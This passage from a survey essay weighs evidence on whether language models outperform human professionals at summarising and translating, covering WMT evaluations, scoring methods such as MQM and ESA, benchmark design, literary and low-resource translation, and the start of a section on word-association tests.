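The novels are the closest thing here to a book-length test. The human references were editors' synopses of whole story arcs, and they again did better than the models' summaries. Faithfulness is especially hard to judge at that length, because a judge has to remember a lot of plot to notice a summary's errors. Other work on books has mostly compared models with one another. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier finding that Claude models summarised books more faithfully than GPT models did, but this doesn't show whether either could match a person who had read the book.

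### Where models are better

There is good evidence that language models summarise short, self-contained texts better than people who wrote their summaries in passing or in a hurry. The clearest cases are Reddit posts and routine medical notes. The claim holds best for general readers who want a quick, readable overview, and when summaries are judged on clarity and fluency. In evidence from 2023, models tied with paid freelancers on short news articles. Current models may well do better than the freelancers, but none of these studies has repeated the comparison with them.

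On the evidence so far, language models do not summarise long or specialised texts, such as laws and novels, better than careful human writers. Nor are their summaries better for doctors and researchers who need to know exactly how far a finding extends. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek left out limits on findings that the expert writers at *NEJM Journal Watch* kept. Those three models are now old, and the five that lost to people in 2026 already have successors, so newer models may do better.

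Language models have a clear advantage over people in the range of languages they can summarise. Kocmi and colleagues asked models to summarise product and restaurant reviews in 14 languages, and in 86.3% of cases the summary had to be in a language that none of the reviews used. Few people could do that for even a handful of the language combinations. Without a model, a traveller who wants the gist of some Korean, Czech and Turkish restaurant reviews in Swedish would realistically skip the reviews rather than hire a professional summariser, so even a slightly unfaithful summary is usually an improvement.

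## Do language models translate ordinary text better than professionals?

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Two groups soon disputed this. Samuel Läubli and colleagues objected that the raters had judged sentences one at a time, and found that human translations did better when raters read whole documents. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that expert translators noticed differences that other raters missed, and that some of the Chinese test articles had been translated from English.

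Both objections matter in practice. If a translation calls the same official a minister in one paragraph and a secretary in the next, each sentence may be fine by itself, and only someone who reads the whole article will notice. Translated text tends to be plainer than original writing, so it is easier for a system to translate.

WMT has since changed its tests to address these objections. In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues report that professional annotators judged the translations, systems received whole documents, and no source text was itself a translation. Under these stricter rules, models have outscored human translators in many language pairs since 2024. In the newest results, from 2026, human translators ranked first again, though perhaps only because they handled video well.

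### How MQM and ESA score a translation

Both of WMT's methods start with an annotator who marks errors. Suppose a German lease says, "Der Mietvertrag kann frühestens zum 31. März gekündigt werden", which means the tenancy can end on 31 March at the earliest. A system translates this as "The rental contract can be quit on 31 March at the latest." It has made one serious error, "latest" instead of "earliest", and chosen one clumsy word, "quit", where an English lease would use "terminated".

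Under MQM, the annotator marks "latest", classifies it as a mistranslation and labels it major. She then marks "quit", classifies it as an error of terminology and labels it minor. The usual formula gives the translation a penalty:

penalty = 5 × major errors + minor errors = 5 × 1 + 1 = 6

A system's score is its average penalty, so lower is better. Classifying the errors is laborious. The core version of MQM has 36 subcategories of error and the full version has about 200, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025).

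Under ESA, the annotator marks the same two words, one as a major error and the other as minor, but doesn't classify the errors by type. She then scores the passage from 0 to 100, on a scale where 33 means some of the meaning is preserved and 66 means most of it is. She might give this translation 45, and a stricter colleague might give it 30. WMT ranks systems by this score, which isn't calculated from the marked errors.

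The two methods can disagree. A translation with the right date and six minor errors also gets an MQM penalty of 6, but an ESA annotator could reasonably give it 75. The tenant would prefer this translation to the first one.

Small differences between systems' average scores may be due to chance, so WMT groups systems into clusters. Systems share a cluster if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between their scores, and the top cluster is the winning cluster. A human translation in the winning cluster may be the best or only tied with the best, while one outside it has lost to at least one system by more than chance would explain.

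### WMT24 and WMT25

In 2024, human references reached the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, they reached it in only 6 of 15.

The 2025 test covered 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the organisers collected 24 from language models and online translation services. Human annotators judged half of the 30 language pairs. The best system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the other models in 14 pairs. With dozens of systems, one might beat the human translation in any given pair by luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation when a single system leads almost everywhere.

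The texts were harder than most of what people want translated. For news, social media posts and speech, the organisers used a program to predict from the source text alone how well machines would translate each document, and kept those with the worst predictions. For English news they used only opinion pieces, which have a more complex style than reports of events. Since the program estimates difficulty for machines, any advantage from this selection probably went to the human translators.

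Models now make few serious errors on typical documents. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes training a translation model at the company Cohere. After only the first stage of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the researchers had to search for difficult texts to train it further.

WMT25 also showed why human judges are still needed. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the top systems. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that automatic scores might be biased in this way.

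Automatic scores are especially unreliable when all the translations are good. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic methods picked the translation that human annotators had scored highest, using English texts from WMT25 with eight translations each. Random guessing would succeed about 12.5% of the time. For translations into Chinese, standard metrics succeeded between 14% and 18% of the time. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, but their best results were only 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian.

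A more basic failure is that automatic metrics can favour translations in the wrong language. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) combined two widely used metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations into Kazakh for each of 198 English documents. Of the chosen translations, 54 weren't in Kazakh, and 51 of those were in Russian. The metrics give high scores to fluent text that matches the source's meaning, almost regardless of its language. A high automatic score therefore can't establish that a system translates better than a professional.

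### Errors in human references

Human references sometimes lose because they contain mistakes. In some WMT tests, annotators mark errors in the reference as well as in the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results of the MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
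| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
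| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

References came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Most of the pairs changed from year to year, so different languages or translators could explain some of the drop. In English–German, the only pair included in all three years, the better reference fell from first place to sixth.

Between 19% and 87% of the references' segments (passages of roughly a paragraph or less) had at least one marked error. This share is a poor guide to how a reference compares with the machines. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 came first even though most of its segments had errors. The English–Spanish reference of 2024 had the smallest share of faulty segments of any reference but came eighth, behind seven systems. Strict annotators will also find something to mark in almost any long passage. Kim and colleagues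 compare only ranks between years, because the annotators, guidelines and types of text changed.

Coming first is also a demanding standard. If all 15 entries in the Spanish test had been equally good, the human translation would have had only a one in 15 chance of coming first. It came eighth, exactly in the middle, which fits a tie between the translator and a typical competitor at least as well as a general defeat. But the best system beat the reference in every 2024 language pair, and someone who wants a translation can choose the best system.

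Some of the errors are ones careful professionals shouldn't make. Every set of references contained material that wasn't in the source. Mistakes with names made up 2.6% to 14.7% of the references' errors in the three evaluations that recorded them separately. Such mistakes can also distort automatic scoring. When Kim and colleagues swapped names in the references for other names, some metrics reversed their ranking of the two systems in up to 8 of 36 comparisons.

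A reference is a single translation, and its quality depends on who produced it and how much time they had. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 ranked twelfth of 16, more likely because it was poor than because the systems had made a breakthrough. Such a reference is professional only in the sense that someone commissioned it, so beating it is weak evidence that a model translates better than professionals.

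### What slower judges found

Annotators may also judge too quickly to find the errors that distinguish one good translation from another. The median WMT annotator spent 34 seconds on each segment under ESA. Popov and colleagues gave the same kind of work to better-qualified people with more time. They used the human reference and the translations by the seven top-rated systems from WMT24's English–Russian test, with 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and speech. Thirteen professional translators with degrees in translation or linguistics judged them after passing a test and an interview.

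The translators used a new method called RATE. They marked each error in a translated segment, gave it a severity from 1 to 5, and then scored the segment from 1 to 100 for accuracy (whether it preserves the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally and correctly). They spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment, about 11 times as long as WMT's annotators, and found about seven times as many errors, 4.66 per segment compared with 0.65.

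Some of these errors were serious. If severities 4 and 5 count as major, the translators found 1.74 major errors per segment, while WMT's annotators had found 0.22. The translators also marked 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, so they mostly added to the earlier findings.

Most of the improvement seems to come from who the evaluators were and how long they took. A second group of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ordinary ESA. They took 2.46 minutes and found 3.34 errors per segment, about five times as many errors as WMT's annotators had found with the same method. But the two slower groups often disagreed about individual errors. The in-house evaluators marked 52% of the errors that the professional translators marked, and the translators marked 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked.

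The table shows the professional translators' scores. The last column is the total severity of all the errors in a segment, so lower is better.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Total severity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 11.25 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 12.15 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 12.56 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 13.97 |
| Unbabel Tower 70B | 76.06 | 81.05 | 14.19 |
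| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 15.87 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.48 | 77.26 | 16.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.36 | 68.98 | 19.55 |

Two of the seven systems beat the human translator on accuracy, but none did on fluency. The old worry about machine translation was the opposite, that it would read smoothly but get the meaning wrong. Claude 3.5 preserved the meaning slightly better than the human translator but wrote much less natural Russian. On total severity, the top three were statistically tied.

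The professional judges raised the human reference's rank on one measure and lowered it on another. WMT's annotators had placed it third of these eight on the 0-to-100 scale, but it came first when the professionals' accuracy and fluency scores were averaged. On MQM penalties, it fell from first under WMT's annotators to third under the professionals. Whether the person or the machine wins therefore depends on how much weight fluency gets, and readers of a safety notice would probably weight it differently from readers of a magazine profile.

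Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was among those rated. It finished fourth overall and sixth on accuracy, so the results are not especially favourable to it. But the researchers also argue that existing methods give fluency too little weight, and Yandex's system did better on fluency, where it came third. Such conflicts of interest are common in this field. The Cohere paper's lead author discloses that he also organises the WMT task in which Cohere's model competed. Popov and colleagues have published their annotations, so other researchers can at least check them.

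The study covers one language pair and only systems from 2024. Newer models may have caught up on fluency, but showing that would require equally careful judges.

### WMT26

For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) planned to evaluate all systems with a contrastive method, in which annotators see several translations of the same text at once. The plan encouraged human translators to post-edit, or correct a machine's translation, instead of starting from scratch, and it included no human translation for many language pairs. The findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" refers to a sampling method that decides which translations annotators see, so that even a very large number of systems can get human scores.

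The comparison included human translations, and those made from scratch came first. Kanojia and colleagues, who also competed, worked this out from the released annotations for 16 language pairs and 44 systems. Post-edited translations came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. The ranks differ because each video clip counted as one segment and one document, while a news article could contain a dozen segments. Counting by document therefore gives much more weight to speech, where the post-editors did best.

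The overall ranking is a rough guide, because annotators didn't score every system on the same texts and human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues report a fairer comparison, using identical segments, for their own entry, which consists of translations that a program selected from the output of seven models.

| Same segments, scores from 0 to 100 | Human, from scratch | Kanojia and colleagues' entry |
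|---|---|---|
| All material | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| Speech | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| Everything else | 83.8 | 80.2 |

The human translators did as well on speech as on everything else, while the machine entry did far worse on speech. One likely reason is that annotators judged these translations against the original video, while many systems relied on a transcript. Systems received the video and an automatic transcript that contained errors. If the transcript has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty", a faithful translation of it is still wrong.

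Other systems did better than this entry, so its defeat doesn't settle the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, scored 4.3 points higher than the entry on text-only documents and 9.3 points higher on those with a video or screenshot. The entry scored 3.6 points below the from-scratch human translations on material other than speech and 14.3 points below them on speech. If Gemini's advantage also holds in the six language pairs with human translations, it was about level with the human translators on written material, or slightly ahead, and clearly behind them on speech. This is only an estimate, because Gemini's figures come from all 16 pairs, but it suggests that the human translators ranked first mostly because of the videos.

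The new way of judging, in which judges see several translations at once, may also have helped the human translators. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on English–Japanese translations from WMT25, with professional translators judging nine systems and one professional human translation. When the judges saw one translation at a time, the human translation came fifth of ten, 4.9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they saw three at a time, it came third, 1.9 points behind.

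Comparing translations side by side makes some errors easier to find, because a correct phrase in one draws attention to a wrong phrase in another. This may expose machine errors that look plausible in isolation. The experiment used only 38 documents, so the change in rank could partly be noise, and Gemini stayed ahead of the human translation throughout. Still, the change is a reason to be cautious about earlier results in which annotators saw each translation alone.

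WMT26 therefore leaves open whether models or professionals translate ordinary writing better. The best models now seem to translate news articles and similar text about as well as a typical professional, and often to preserve the meaning better. The systems in WMT26 date from before July 2026, and newer models may already do better.

### When judging takes as much skill as translating

All these results depend on the judge being able to recognise the better translation. That was safe to assume when machines made obvious mistakes, but it is much less safe when both translations are good, because the judge then has to know the subject, both languages and the usual wording as well as the translator does, and decide in a fraction of the time.

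Professional judges now disagree a great deal about translation quality. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators, all with degrees in English, score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of their scores for the same translation averaged about 16 points out of 100. Translation experts then revised the scores to produce a standard ranking. The average annotator agreed with the experts on which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The experts had started from the annotators' own scores, which should have made agreement more likely.

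Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. In the tests by Zouhar and colleagues, a professional translator who scored the same Japanese translation twice gave scores 8 to 14 points apart on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. Scores from two different translators differed by 17 to 20 points. The systems and the human translation at the top of the table were often less than five points apart.

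Random disagreement like this mainly increases the number of judgements WMT needs. If a judge's scores are off by about 20 points in either direction, the average over 400 segments is off by only about one point (20 / √400). With enough judgements, WMT can detect quite small differences between systems.

A blind spot that the judges share is worse, because collecting more judgements doesn't reduce it. Suppose a contract contains a legal term whose one correct English equivalent sounds odd to most people. A model uses the correct term, and a human translator without legal training uses a more natural phrase that means something slightly different. Judges without legal training will prefer the human version, whether there is one judge or four hundred. The blind spot can also favour the model, when its mistranslation is the one that sounds natural.

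More careful judging is possible but takes a lot of expert time. Popov and colleagues' translators made 3,976 judgements, which took roughly 400 hours at their median pace and covered fewer than 500 segments in one language pair. WMT25 had people judge 15 language pairs.

Language models could judge translations far more cheaply than people, and by some measures they already do it as well. Tencent's automatic judge agreed with the experts 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. Its scores for the same translation also varied by only about 3 points between runs. But this consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a program can make the same mistake every time.

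At WMT26, for example, a language-model judge called *FACET*, entered in the conference's evaluation task, gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations made from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human annotators ranked the translations from scratch first. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the judge either rewards polished text or prefers translations that follow the structure of the source and marks down freer ones. The second is more likely, because nothing in the human scores indicates that the translations from scratch were unpolished. Anyone who relied on this judge alone would conclude that professionals working without a machine are mediocre.

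Training better judges runs into the same difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere found that using human annotations to teach their model to detect errors barely improved it, possibly because the annotations were inconsistent, so they used a stronger model's judgements instead. When they used a language-model judge to train the translator, translation got worse in a few languages with little training data, because the judge was weak in those languages.

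So when a model outscores a professional translator, other professionals, reading quickly, have usually given its translations higher marks on average. That is evidence of quality, and probably enough for most everyday purposes. For a text where a missed error could have serious consequences, it would be better to test what readers can do with the translation, for example by giving the translated lease to tenants and asking when they can move out. If a tenant answers "by 31 March", that reveals the major error, even if the tenant knows no German.

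## Which translations do people still do better?

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects texts that leading models translate badly, each with a written statement of what a correct translation has to get right. It shows that models still fail on many sentences that people can translate, but the way the texts were collected exaggerates the human lead. People also still do better at fiction, though only slightly in English, and at some languages with little written text, where their lead can be very large.

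### How contributors build an example

The first version contains the 3,456 examples accepted before 1 September 2026, in 109 languages. Of these, 95% are written texts, which average 20 words. The rest use images, audio or video.

A contributor chooses two languages, writes a text in one and translates it correctly into the other. The platform then shows translations of the same text by up to ten models. The contributor looks for mistakes and writes one or more verification rules, each of which a translation either passes or fails. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The contributor can submit the example only if the human translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the ten machine translations do. Another contributor, fluent in both languages, then checks that the errors matter and that an expert translator could have passed with the same information.

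One example is the translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" from English into Czech. The English word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, which also means "sister", refers to a woman. The translator therefore has to work out the nurses' sex from the only clue, the word "men's". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a form of *sestra*, so in their versions two women hold the men's record. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, which is masculine. The rule for this example forbids *sestra* and similar words because the nurses are men.

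The human version also has a small flaw, since *zdravotníci* is broader than "nurses" and closer to "health workers". It still passes, because the rule covers only the nurses' sex. A translation that passes the rules has avoided a particular error but may have other faults.

Many of the traps are ordinary. The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks for the English word for *formaggio*. Most models translated *formaggio* as well and produced "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. In a Korean dialogue, an apple seller politely calls an elderly customer "grandmother", and most models mistranslated this to make her the seller's actual grandmother. Other examples are closer to puzzles, such as an English sentence written without vowels that the translator must put into German, also without vowels.

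### Why the human score is so high

Zouhar and colleagues scored 29 models on 911 of the text examples, chosen mainly for their difficulty. The table shows some of the results. In the first column, the open model Gemma 4 checked the translations against the rules. In the second, Gemma 4 scored them from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. The last two columns give scores from human annotators, who rated a smaller sample and only some of the models.

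| Translation | Passed all rules | Gemma 4's score, no rules | People's score, no rules | People's score, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
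| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human pass rate was bound to be close to 100%, because an example is included only if its human translation passes, and the same person wrote the translation and the rules. That person also knew where the trap was, so the 99.1% doesn't show how many of these sentences a professional would translate correctly without a warning.

The test's design also partly explains the models' low scores. If no more than two of ten models can pass an example, the ten models that contributors saw can't average much above 20%, and they averaged 15%. The other 19 models are a fairer test, because contributors never saw their translations. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 21.0% of the examples, and Kimi K3 passed 18.0%. So the examples are also hard for models they weren't designed to trip up, although some of those models are close relatives of the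 ones that contributors saw. Most of the models now have successors, which may do better.

These percentages don't estimate how well a model translates typical text, and Zouhar and colleagues say so plainly, calling the collection a stress test. Even if a model got only one sentence in a thousand badly wrong, determined contributors could still fill a benchmark with such sentences. The contributors had a reason to keep trying, since ten accepted examples made them co-authors. On average, they made ten attempts before they had a valid example.

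Other people also rated the human translations higher. Twenty-two annotators, fluent in both languages, rated 317 examples in 19 language pairs, first without the rules and then with them. On a 100-point scale, the human translations scored 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's without the rules and 22.7 points higher with them.

The rules probably helped the annotators notice real errors they had missed, but may also have made them care more about the contributor's favourite difficulty than they otherwise would. The human translations' scores rose by 9.4 points once the annotators could see the rules, so they must have changed their minds about some choices they had first marked down. The smaller gap better indicates how much an ordinary reader would notice.

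Gemma 4 was a much worse judge without the rules. It scored the human translations below those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several weaker models. This makes sense for the nurses sentence, because a model that overlooks "men's" when translating it will probably overlook it again when judging someone else's translation.

### Noticing a difficulty and resolving it

In one experiment, giving models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%.

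Zouhar and colleagues conclude that models can usually handle these difficulties but can't identify them in advance. The nurses example fits this explanation well. A leading model has surely learned masculine Czech words for people who work in hospitals, and that men hold men's records, but it doesn't connect the two facts while translating a simple sentence. The Italian cheese example is similar, since models have already learned what *formaggio* means.

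But some rules practically give the model the answer it will be graded on. In one French example, a teenager uses *mon pain* (literally "my bread") to mean "my crush", and the rule includes that meaning. A model that wrote "my bread" probably didn't know the slang, so the rule supplied missing knowledge as well as pointing out a problem. In a Hausa example about the rainy season, the rule likewise specifies that the rain is heavy or torrential.

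Language-model judges that didn't use the rules gave the translations an average score of 85.9 when the translator had seen the human rules, up from 68.6, so the models probably weren't only learning to satisfy the checker. The higher scores don't show whether the models had lacked attention or knowledge, because supplying either would improve a translation.

The comparison between human rules and the models' own rules is also uneven, because contributors wrote theirs after seeing the machines' mistakes, while the models had only the source text. A person who saw only the sentence about the nurses might also fail to predict that gender would cause trouble. A model that can't interpret a slang expression also can't write a useful rule about it.

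The published average combines failures to notice a difficult word with failures to know how to translate it. A cleaner experiment would point to the word without explaining it, for example by telling the model to take care with "nurses". The main problem would be noticing if pass rates rose almost as much as they did with the full rules, and knowledge if they barely changed.

Some separate evidence suggests that models are bad at finding their own mistakes. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models revise their own translations of literary texts up to four times. Professional translators then compared the first and last versions from one model, DeepSeek-V3. When they had a preference, they chose the revised version 97.5% of the time for fluency and 76.1% for accuracy. In German, the accuracy figure was only 51.9%, close to chance.

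In a larger evaluation of four models, covering more than a million translated words, asking the models in general terms to improve their translations raised one model's accuracy score and slightly lowered the other three. Asking them to list their errors before revising made little difference. Tan and colleagues also checked whether DeepSeek-V3 mostly changed the words it had been least certain of when it first translated, but its uncertainty predicted the changes no better than chance. The model seems to have polished the whole text instead of looking for weak points. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so current models may revise more carefully, but the results fit the view that noticing errors is a large part of the problem.

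### Do readers prefer human translations of novels?

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how well models translate fiction. It compares machine translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with the published English translations. Each opening is about 8,000 words long in English.

The machine translations came from a much more elaborate process than most people use when they ask a chatbot for a translation. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the original and wrote guidelines on style and terminology. GPT-5.4 translated the text in pieces, and the two models reviewed the pieces and sent weak ones back for revision. They then reviewed the assembled excerpt for consistency.

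The judges were 15 keen readers, who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year. Each judged two novels, with two readers per novel. They read one complete version and answered questions about it, then did the same with the other, without knowing which was the human translation and which was the machine's. One of the two readers started with the human translation and the other with the machine's. At least a day later, they compared the versions again, side by side, in passages of about 300 words.

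After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, or 63%. That could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 44% to 80%. Their preference was clearer in the side-by-side passages, where they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The machine versions were more uneven. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine passages, compared with 12% of the human passages. Their most common complaint about the machine versions was sentence structure. In one Polish novel, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience" where the human translator wrote that they "won't do what they're told to". A reader has to stop for a moment to understand the machine's phrase.

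Results varied more between books than between languages. The share of passages in which readers preferred the machine translation ranged from 4% for one novel to 88% for another, *Hooked*, where both readers consistently preferred the machine version. A publisher could therefore find a model better or worse than a particular translator, even if human translators are better on average.

Readers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart. After reading both, they identified the machine's version in 17 of 30 cases, when guessing would give 15. In 28 cases, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. They may have liked a text more because they thought a person had written it, or they may have assumed that the better text must be human. Either way, prejudice against machines can't explain much of the human lead, because the readers often mistook the machine's version for the human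 one.

This study measured the experience of reading, not accuracy. It also had few readers, and the two readers for each book preferred the same full excerpt for only six of the 15 books. Nobody read a whole novel, so the results don't show whether the machine could keep a character's voice consistent for 300 pages.

Tests of translation into English may also overstate how well the models translate. In a small follow-up with two books, five native speakers read translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages (93%), and four of the five identified the machine's version. The human translator into Polish used the ordinary word for an obituary, while the machine wrote the equivalent of "posthumous press articles". Some of these readers were researchers and volunteers, and Ferstler and colleagues describe the result as exploratory,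 but such a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Fluency and faithfulness in fiction

Translators have long argued about whether a translation should read naturally or stay close to the original. The Last Translation Benchmark includes a Greek idiom that literally means "Go cry, Charalambos", which people use when something has gone disastrously wrong. A literal translation baffles the reader, while "It was a complete disaster" conveys the meaning but leaves out the name.

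Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for this conflict in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels. They compared human translations with those of Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open translation model. To measure fluency, they trained a program to distinguish translated English paragraphs from original ones by their sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A paragraph x then gets this score:

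fluency(x) = 1 − P(translation | x)

Here P(translation | x) is the program's estimated probability that the paragraph is a translation. If that probability is 30%, the fluency score is 0.7. The faithfulness score comes from COMET-KIWI, an automatic metric that compares the translation with the original text.

After adjustment for paragraph length, the correlation between the fluency and faithfulness scores was −0.078 for human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma. A correlation of −1 would mean that more fluent paragraphs were always less faithful, so the conflict on these measures is real but tiny. Even for the human translations, one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

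Some of that small effect may come from the metrics. Griebel and Underwood suspect that COMET-KIWI favours translations that keep the structure of the original, which would penalise a good free translation. The reader study supports this, because COMET-KIWI scored the machine versions higher while readers preferred the human ones. The fluency measure's examples of original English were novels from 1800 to 1930, so it may rate modern prose as less "original" than a Victorian translator's. Human paragraphs scored above 0.5 on this measure more often than TranslateGemma's (27.5% against 15.3%), but that is weak evidence that people write more natural English.

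Machine translation may have another weakness that shows only across several books. In a paper for the European Association for Machine Translation (2026), Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove studied translations from English into Dutch by four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models' literary translations had a rich vocabulary and varied grammar. But the machine translations were also more alike than the human ones, and a program could clearly tell the two apart. Someone who reads ten novels a year translated this way might begin to find that their authors sound oddly similar.

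### Languages with little written text

Language models learn from text, so they are at a disadvantage in languages that people mostly speak or seldom publish in. These "low-resource languages" still differ enormously from one another. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, tested translation from English into two West African languages. Human raters gave the Hausa translations between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, and the Fongbe translations between 1.0 and 2.2. A competent bilingual would almost certainly do better in Fongbe. GPT-4o did best in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe, so a model's good result in one African language is weak evidence of how well it will translate another.

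In extreme cases, models fail on even the simplest sentences. One task in the Last Translation Benchmark is to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, into Arabic. The machine outputs included "Who are you?" and "Have you seen the rabbit?" Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate it, which was more useful than a wrong translation.

*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and machine translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of East Timor. Evaluators rated the human translations significantly higher for medical accuracy and fluency, but they gave both kinds high ratings, so the human advantage seems fairly modest.

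*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested four leading models in eight languages and concluded that they preserved meaning equally well in languages with a lot of available text and languages with little. But it relied on automatic metrics, chiefly ones that use embedding models to compare texts. Adjovi and colleagues found that BERTScore, which also uses embeddings, was nearly useless in Hausa and Fongbe because almost any two texts in the same language scored above 0.99. The medical study used different languages and a different metric, LaBSE, so its conclusion may well be right for those languages, but it would be more convincing if bilingual readers had confirmed it.

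Human judgement is less reliable here too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that annotators agree with one another much less on low-resource language pairs. A difference as large as the one between Hausa and Fongbe would be clear even with a lot of disagreement, but a small human lead might not be.

Part of the problem may be that models use too little of their vocabulary. In another paper for the European Association for Machine Translation, Qian and Scherrer tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured how much of its vocabulary for the target language each model used. Models that used less of it tended to translate worse. Pairs that didn't include English also scored consistently lower. These are correlations based on automatic quality scores, so they don't show that using more of the vocabulary would by itself fix the translations.

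Extra training data seems to help. Researchers at the European Parliament trained an open model on EU legislation and tested it in 23 languages. Irish and Maltese, which have relatively little text, gained the most, and the trained model beat the much more general Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a project on communication with asylum seekers, giving models similar examples from a collection of just 358 translated sentences also helped low-resource languages most. Both results suggest that some of the human advantage could disappear without a new kind of model, though neither shows that the models reached the level of a professional translator.

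Even a well-documented language has technical terms that appear in few texts. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in Ancient Greek about medicine and philosophy. Specialists marked the errors, and critical errors were more likely in passages with rare terms. A scholar could therefore count how often each term occurs in surviving Greek texts and check the translations of passages with the rarest terms first.

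## Do language models outscore people on word-association tests?

Word-association tests are much easier to score than summaries and translations, which people judge slowly and often disagree about. This is because the answers are single words, and a program can measure how far apart their meanings are. GPT-4 outscored the average person on the best-known test, the Divergent Association Task. Newer models haven't consistently improved on GPT-4's score, and people near the top of the human range still do better. In a different test, where each word has to suggest the next, leading models of 2025 scored about the same as ordinary Americans and lower than professional actors.

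### Why psychologists test association

In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative thinking consists of combining ideas, and that more distant ideas make more creative combinations. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair", but someone who also thinks of "multiplication" can combine more distant ideas. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) describes two theories of why some people are better at making distant associations. Their memories may link remote ideas more readily, or they may be better at suppressing the obvious answer.

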